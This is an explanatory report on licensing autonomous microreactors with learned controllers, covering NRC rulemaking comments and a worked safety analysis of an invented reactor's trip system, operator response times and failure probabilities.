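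The comparison is fair for accident consequences, which the 1 rem limit controls directly, but less convincing for remote control. PUR-1 has wired trip buttons, people in the building and a learned controller limited to a weak rod. A reactor producing 5 MW of electricity makes more than 500 times as much heat as PUR-1, and its controller would need far more reactivity to follow demand. Even the Breakthrough Institute expects the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation to help determine whether Part 57 works or only creates "a new set of boundary problems".

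In its comments on Part 53, New York State welcomed the possibility of smaller crews where a plant could meet its safety objectives in other ways. But it opposed the general licence for operators and wanted medical standards similar to those for other licensed operators. It also thought that separate staffing plans for each plant would make it harder for states and the public to understand and challenge a plant's obligations. The NRC replied that operators at self-reliant plants have minimal effect on safety, and that the staffing plans will be public.

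This reply works for the accidents in the safety analysis, but less well for the shutdown command, which matters most in events that the analysis missed. If a lone operator at a remote station falls ill, the plant loses that protection, possibly without anyone noticing. Medical examinations would make this less likely, and a device that requires the operator to respond every few minutes, like those in train cabs, would detect an incapacitated operator whatever the cause.

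Hybrid Power Technologies wanted every plant to have one person on site with authority over the whole shift, because it blamed poor management for early major accidents. The NRC considered this too restrictive. For a microreactor in a remote town, a full-time manager might cost more than the added safety is worth. Training someone nearby to use a wired trip button would be much cheaper, and the button would work without the link.

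Mass production would make it more likely that some reactor in a fleet fails to trip. Part 57 would let one application cover any number of reactors of essentially the same design, and later applicants could rely on what the NRC had already approved. If each reactor needs one trip a year and the trip fails once in 100,000 demands, a single reactor would fail to trip about once in 100,000 years, but a fleet of 500 would have such a failure about once in 200 years. Every reactor would also share any flaw in the design. But a large fleet gains operating experience quickly, so its owners may find a flaw sooner if they investigate every trip as carefully as the NRC required after Salem.

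### What regulators say about AI

Part 53's sections on operators have no special requirements for learned controllers. Regulators have mostly discussed AI in non-binding papers. In September 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend considering both how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. A controller that moves rods without human approval has a lot of autonomy, but an independent trip can make its failures much less serious.

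A month later, the NRC published a review by the Southwest Research Institute of possible gaps in its guidance for AI. One kind of gap was guidance that assumes a person will carry out an action. Some of these assumptions may be outdated, but a person must still carry out a manual trip. If a program pressed the button for the operator, the trip would be automatic and the plant would no longer have a manual one.

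Tom Gurdziel, who commented as an individual, suggested that the NRC name digital software and controls as a way for a self-reliant plant to meet the criterion on human error. In its March 2026 replies, the NRC refused because the criterion calls for highly robust protection, such as inherent features or specially engineered safeguards. In another reply, however, it left applicants free to meet the criteria for self-reliant plants through automation, inherent characteristics or other methods.

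These replies are compatible if software can be part of a protective system but does not count as robust merely because it replaces a person. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify a plant's self-reliant status with a learned controller, and easier to show that the reactor's physics and a conventional automatic trip keep it safe whatever the controller does.

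## A worked safety analysis of a reactor under autonomous control

A developer who wants a safety argument that doesn't rely on a learned controller has to show that the trip works whatever the controller does. The reactor in this example is invented, and its figures are illustrative.

The reactor produces 15 MW of heat. A learned controller moves four control rods and sets the speed of the coolant pumps. Another four rods stay fully withdrawn, and the controller cannot move them. When power exceeds 118%, the protection system opens breakers that cut the current to all eight rod drives. The operator has a button with its own wires to the same breakers. The delayed neutron fraction, β, is 650 pcm. Each 1% rise in power heats the core enough to remove 10 pcm of reactivity. Fuel damage begins above 150% power.

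### The worst command the hardware allows

The analysis assumes that the controller withdraws all four rods together at the motors' top speed, whether or not this is likely, which adds 5 pcm of reactivity a second. The motors and gears, not the controller's software, must set this speed limit.

If feedback is ignored, the reactivity reaches β after 650/5 = 130 seconds, and the reactor is then critical on prompt neutrons alone. Power passes the trip setting long before that. The table gives approximate times from the point-kinetics equations, starting at full power.

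| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Power reaches the 118% trip setting | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Power reaches the 150% fuel limit | 18 seconds | 105 seconds |

Suppose the sensors, logic and breakers take one second to respond and the rods take two more to fall. Without feedback, the controller has added 65 pcm, a tenth of β, by the time the rods are in, and power has stayed below 130%. The automatic trip is therefore easily sufficient for this fault at full power.

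During startup, a trip at 118% of full power might come too late. If the same withdrawal begins with the reactor just critical at a millionth of full power, there is no heating to oppose it, and power takes about a minute and a half to reach 118%. By then the reactivity is about 70% of β, and power is growing by a factor of e in less than two seconds. The reactor needs a lower trip setting during startup, or a trip on the rate of rise like the one at PUR-1.

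A slower command can be worse than the fastest one. The controller could hold power at 117% for weeks without causing a trip, so the analyst has to show that the fuel can tolerate this. It could also slow the pumps to 40% while keeping power at 100%. The coolant would then heat up two and a half times as much as usual on its way through the core, even though power never reached the trip setting. The invented reactor therefore needs a trip on the ratio of power to coolant flow, which *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019) puts first on its preliminary list of trip measurements for a helium-cooled reactor.

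A weak auxiliary rod like PUR-1's would avoid most of this work, but this controller has to follow demand over a wide range.

### How much time an operator needs

If the automatic trip fails, the operator must act between the alarm at 118% and fuel damage at 150%. For the fastest withdrawal, this interval is 8 seconds without feedback and about 65 seconds with it. The operators at Salem took 25 seconds in the second event, which would have been fast enough to prevent fuel damage here only with feedback.

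A safety analysis needs better evidence than that before it can credit a manual action, that is, rely on it to meet a safety limit. The human factors chapter of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* gives guidance on this. The applicant uses the plant's behaviour to calculate the time available for the action, and a detailed list of the operators' tasks to calculate the time required. The NRC expects the time available to exceed the time required by a margin that allows for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time it would take to recover from any single credible mistake.

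Suppose an operator of the invented reactor needs one minute to acknowledge the alarm, two to check an independent power reading, three to find the right procedure, and one to press the button and confirm that the rods have fallen. The time required is seven minutes. If the worst credible mistake is following the wrong procedure, and recovering from it takes ten minutes, the analysis must show that the operator has at least 17 minutes.

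To raise power from 118% to 150%, the controller has to add about 320 pcm of reactivity to overcome feedback. At 5 pcm a second this takes 64 seconds, which is too short for the analyst to credit the manual trip. The rise takes at least 17 minutes only if the controller adds less than about 0.3 pcm a second. The NRC also reviews an action more closely when the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes. To avoid this closer review, the controller would have to add less than about 0.14 pcm a second.

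The developer could fit slower motors, but the reactor would follow demand slowly. Changing power by 50% takes about 500 pcm, which requires 100 seconds at the original speed and nearly half an hour at 0.3 pcm a second. The alternative is an automatic backup that does not share the main trip's software. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) covers the choice between such a backup and other measures. The NRC's advice on manual actions supports such a backup, because it recommends considering automation whenever operators cannot act in time.

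Estimates of how long operators take to act are easy to get wrong. The NRC wants a separate group to check them, using at least two methods when the margin is small. It also warns that the time intervals in a 1994 industry standard came from analogue control rooms and may not suit digital ones. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) has since replaced that standard.

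### The chance that nothing trips the reactor

The formula for two trip paths that share equipment gives the probability of a failed trip on each demand:

P = s + (1 − s) × a × m

For the invented reactor, the shared breakers and rods fail with a probability s of 0.000001, and the automatic logic fails with a probability a of 0.0001. The manual path fails with a probability m of 0.011, with 0.01 from the operator and 0.001 from the button and its wires. The probability that the reactor fails to shut down is therefore about 0.0000021, or roughly one failure in 480,000 demands.

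These figures assume that the demand is independent of the failures. A fault in the controller can make that assumption false. Suppose the operator's screen shows the controller's estimate of power, and the estimate stays at 100% while the real power climbs. If the operator then fails to act half the time, m rises to 0.501.

| Kind of demand | a | m | Failure to trip, per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
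| Slow fault, correct displays | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.0000021 |
| Slow fault, misleading displays | 0.0001 | 0.501 | 0.000051 |
| Fault too fast for an operator | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00010 |
| Slow fault whose cause also disables the automatic logic once in 100 demands | 0.0101 | 0.011 | 0.00011 |

Misleading displays make a failed trip about 24 times more likely, even though every part of the trip equipment is as reliable as before. A flaw shared by the controller and the automatic logic has a larger effect, even if it appears only once in 100 demands.

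Multiplying by the number of demands gives the yearly risk. With one slow, correctly displayed fault a year, the reactor fails to trip about once in 480,000 years. Now suppose that a new controller causes ten demands a year, and one of them comes with misleading displays:

9 × 0.0000021 + 1 × 0.000051 ≈ 0.00007 a year

This is about one failure in 14,000 years. The single demand with misleading displays accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, so the analyst needs to know what kinds of demands occur as well as how many.

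The least certain figure is s. Confirming it would take about three million trials without a failure, by the same calculation as for the CANDU injection system. If a hidden flaw in equipment that the rods share, such as the drainage piping at Browns Ferry, made s 0.00001, the best case in the table would be about five times worse, and better operators would make almost no difference.

### Looking for shared parts

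The formula is only as reliable as the evidence that the paths are separate. Preckshot's 1994 *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* gives the rules for dividing equipment into blocks. In what Preckshot calls a type 1 failure, a single cause makes the instrumentation disturb the plant and also stops the trip from responding. These failures usually begin with a sensor or signal that control and protection share.

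Designers need physical separation, isolation, shielding and separate power supplies to keep an electrical fault inside one block. Containing a software fault requires that blocks share no memory, pass data in only one direction, check what they receive and keep working if the network fails. Preckshot doubts that two programs on the same computer can count as separate blocks if only the operating system keeps them apart. A developer who ran the controller and the trip logic on one machine would have to assume that both fail together.

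For the invented reactor, the search might look like this:

| Shared item | How one fault could cause a demand and defeat the trip | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | A voltage surge damages the controller and the trip logic | Traces each supply back to its source |
| Sensor | A low power reading makes the controller withdraw rods and blinds a protection channel | Assumes that each shared sensor fails, then checks the remaining channels |
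| Data link | Bad data from the controller stops the trip software | Confirms that the hardware allows data out of the protection system but not in |
| Software tools | One compiler puts the same error into both programs | Lists the tools, libraries and chips behind each system |
| Displays | The controller's wrong estimate reassures the operator | Provides a meter with its own detector and wiring |

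The row on tools is the easiest to overlook. Preckshot points out that two suppliers may sell the same circuit board under different names, and that different programs can fail together because they share an operating system. Separate teams of programmers help less than hoped, since the limited evidence suggests they often make similar mistakes. Preckshot considers a non-digital system clearly diverse from a digital one, which favours a wired button over a second computer.

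Preckshot also requires the plant to keep its coolant boundary intact and any radiation dose below a tenth of the accident limit if an expected disturbance occurs while the main protection system is not working. If the invented reactor cannot meet these limits after a withdrawal at 5 pcm a second, it needs the automatic backup.

### Unsafe commands from equipment that works

A search for shared parts finds common failures, but a controller can cause an accident even when every part works. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such cases. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, diagrams who or what controls each part of the plant, and identifies how each command could be unsafe. The analyst then works out why someone or something might give an unsafe command.

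| Command | Not given | Given at the wrong moment | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller withdraws rods | Power falls short of demand | The pumps are slowing down | Power has already reached its target |
| Operator trips the reactor | The automatic trip has failed | The fuel has already overheated | The button opens one breaker but is released before the other opens |

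A controller that withdraws control rods to follow a power target while the pumps are slowing could work against the feedback, as in the EBR-II example. The core would then overheat even though the sensors, motors and software all worked as designed. An analysis limited to broken parts would probably miss this case. Once the analyst has found it, a trip on the ratio of power to flow is a simple remedy.

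*Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia National Laboratories report for the NRC, recommends STPA. STPA suits new designs because the analyst can start with a diagram of functions, before anyone has chosen the equipment. According to an NRC investigation, the nuclear industry began using STPA in about 2011.

NRC staff tried the method in 2023 on a digital protection system, using documents based on a withdrawn reactor design. *Lessons Learned in Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a Nuclear Facility* (Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, 2024) describes their weekly meetings over five months. Among the unsafe commands the staff identified was an operator bypassing a trip that the safety analysis still relied on. The documents were long but did not adequately explain why operators took certain actions. That would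 be a serious gap in an application for an autonomous reactor, where the main novelty is how work is divided between people and the machine.

STPA does not estimate how likely an unsafe command is. Its last step is also difficult with a learned controller, because the controller's built-in assumptions about the plant are hard to inspect. The analyst can still assume that the controller gives each unsafe command and check that the trip stops its effects, without knowing why the controller would give it.

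### Testing the trip

The calculations rely on rods that fall in two seconds and a button that opens the breakers. Staff can test both directly.

Staff time each rod from the trip signal to full insertion, with the coolant at its normal temperature and flow. A rod falling freely through 1.5 metres would take about 0.55 seconds. If a rod takes 1.1 seconds this year and 1.5 seconds next year, it passes the two-second limit both times, but something is slowing it down. Staff should therefore compare each result with earlier ones as well as with the limit.

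A test of the manual shutdown button has to cover the whole path from the button to the breakers. With the reactor subcritical, staff can switch off the controller, the protection computers and the network, then press the button. They should repeat the test while the controller is commanding the rods to withdraw, to show that the command cannot hold them up. Each breaker and each of its coils needs a separate check, because one working breaker is enough to drop the rods and would hide a fault in the other.

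The shutdown margin begins as a calculation. For the invented reactor, it runs as follows:

| Effect after a trip from full power | Reactivity |
|---|---|
| All eight rods go in | −5,000 pcm |
| The most effective rod sticks out | +1,400 pcm |
| Power falls to zero and the fuel cools | +1,000 pcm |
| The coolant falls to its lowest temperature | +900 pcm |
| Xenon decays over several days | +700 pcm |
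| Total | −1,000 pcm |

The core stays 1,000 pcm below criticality. The controller still commands the pumps after a trip and might cool the core more than operators would, so the analyst has to use the lowest temperature the equipment can produce. The rods' starting positions affect how quickly the trip takes effect, but not the final margin for the same fuel, temperature and xenon, because all the rods except the stuck one end up fully inserted. Staff can check the calculation by withdrawing only the most effective rod and confirming that the neutron count levels off.

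The NRC also expects every operating crew at an existing plant to perform a credited action on a simulator that matches the plant and runs in real time. The crews' average time may not exceed the earlier estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. When the action is a backup for failed protection software, the trials should include a range of digital faults and display failures.

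For an autonomous reactor, the most useful trial would start after several quiet hours, preferably at night, and the crew would see a steady but false power reading. Such trials could reveal a bad display or an unclear procedure. They could not prove that the operator fails no more than once in 100 demands, because that would take about 300 trials without a failure, and crews would soon expect the fault.

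### What the national laboratories propose

Cetiner and Ramuhalli wrote their framework at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Transformational Challenge Reactor, a planned demonstration of new manufacturing and control methods. Their autonomous controller is not allowed to perform any safety function, interfere with a safety system or override an operator. If it fails to act in a disturbance, the protection system trips the reactor independently, and interlocks then disable the controller until the protective action is complete. The invented reactor in this analysis needs such an interlock for its pumps because opening the breakers affects only the rods.

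The framework also limits how the controller makes decisions. The bottom layer consists of routine feedback loops. Above it, a finite state machine, a program with a fixed list of conditions and permitted moves between them, handles changes such as startup. Engineers can check mathematically that it never reaches a forbidden condition. In a small example with one pump and one valve, the complete list has twelve conditions. If the pump is running and there is pressure but no flow, the valve must be stuck closed. A valve stuck open gives the same readings as one opened on purpose, so even a fully checkable program may be unable to determine the plant's state. Cetiner and Ramuhalli left the top layer, for more complex decisions, undecided.

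A second report, *Concepts for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors* (Ramuhalli and Cetiner, 2019), lists requirements for the decision program, including that it be testable, explain its decisions, and always give the same output for the same inputs, regardless of its memory. Taken literally, the last requirement would exclude Ramuhalli and Cetiner's own finite state machine, whose next move depends on its current state. The requirement makes more sense if the current state counts as an input. A learned program with fixed settings could then comply, but it would still be difficult to test thoroughly, and its decisions would still be difficult to explain.

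Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) gave machine learning a larger role in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, a study involving Idaho National Laboratory. They built a system that advises operators and tested it on a simulated loss of flow in the EBR-II reactor. Neural networks estimate the highest fuel temperature, which the study assumes no sensor can measure, and predict the effect of each possible action. If the plant later departs too far from the prediction, the system alerts the operator and recommends a trip.

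Lin and colleagues report that the system's advice was reasonable in situations like those in the training data. The check on predictions is a sensible way to detect when the reactor is no longer in such a situation. However, the check uses the same sensors and models as the advice, and an operator still has to act on it. A safety analysis should therefore treat the check as a way to reduce demands on the trip, and give it no credit as a trip path.

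Agarwal (2023), in *Achieving a Level of Autonomy for Autonomous Operation of Microreactors*, proposes six levels of automation for reactors and argues that the NRC's existing levels hold back innovation. A shared scale would help developers describe their designs, but it would not determine how dangerous a controller is, because a highly autonomous program with a weak control rod can do less harm than a simple program with fast motors.

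The Sandia report is more useful on human actions, which Fleming and colleagues sort by when the plant needs them. Extra staff can put equipment stored on-site to use after about eight hours, and help from off-site can arrive after about 24. Any action needed within the first eight hours or so has to be simple, and the people and equipment must already be in place. People who travel to the site could reasonably handle long-term cooling at the invented reactor, but they cannot be relied on to trip the reactor.

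### Can the controller stay outside the safety case?

If the trip is independent and covers the worst command the controller can give, the developer does not have to prove that the learned program is correct. This is the main advantage of the approach, and the invented reactor shows that it can work. The analyst used the speed of the motors, the wiring and the physics of the core, but no information about how the controller had learned.

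The objection is that the risk depends not only on the trip but also on how often the reactor needs it, which depends on the controller. Ramuhalli and Cetiner themselves expect more frequent upsets in microreactors, because demand will change more often and the equipment will have to start, stop and move more. A learned controller might reduce these upsets or add new ones. Its faults may also differ from those the designers analysed, as with the pumps and rods in the STPA example.

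The controller affects the operators as well. The NRC warns that people in highly automated plants may have too little to do, which makes them inattentive. Fleming and colleagues describe a related problem: as automation becomes more reliable, operators understand less of what it is doing and are less able to take over. A better controller could therefore make the manual trip worse. Suppose that an excellent controller causes one demand in ten years instead of one a year, but the operators become so inattentive that m rises from 0.011 to 0.501. The yearly risk is then

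0.1 × 0.000051 = 0.0000051

which is more than twice the original 0.0000021, although the reactor needs a trip only a tenth as often.

The safety case can therefore leave out the program's internal workings, but it must cover the program's effects on the plant and the people. Some of those effects are fairly easy to limit. American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* distinguishes operators who may have to intervene in an autonomous plant from those whose control is limited to a basic manual shutdown. The simpler role suits a manual trip better, because an operator who has to press the button whenever an independent meter passes a marked line does not need to understand what the controller is doing.

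The number of demands is harder to establish in advance. If a controller runs for a year without causing one, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it causes fewer than about three a year. After five such years, the upper limit falls to 0.6 a year. Retraining the controller puts the old evidence in doubt, so a developer who updates it frequently might never have enough evidence to support a low figure. It is safer to assume a high number in the analysis, such as ten a year, and make that number a condition of the licence.

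Staff would then record every demand, including the rod speeds, pump speeds and power at the time, and compare it with the cases the analyst had considered. If the controller caused more than ten demands in a year, or any demand of a kind that nobody had analysed, staff would switch it off until they understood why. The reactor could keep running in the meantime if it also had conventional controls, as Cetiner and Ramuhalli planned for theirs.
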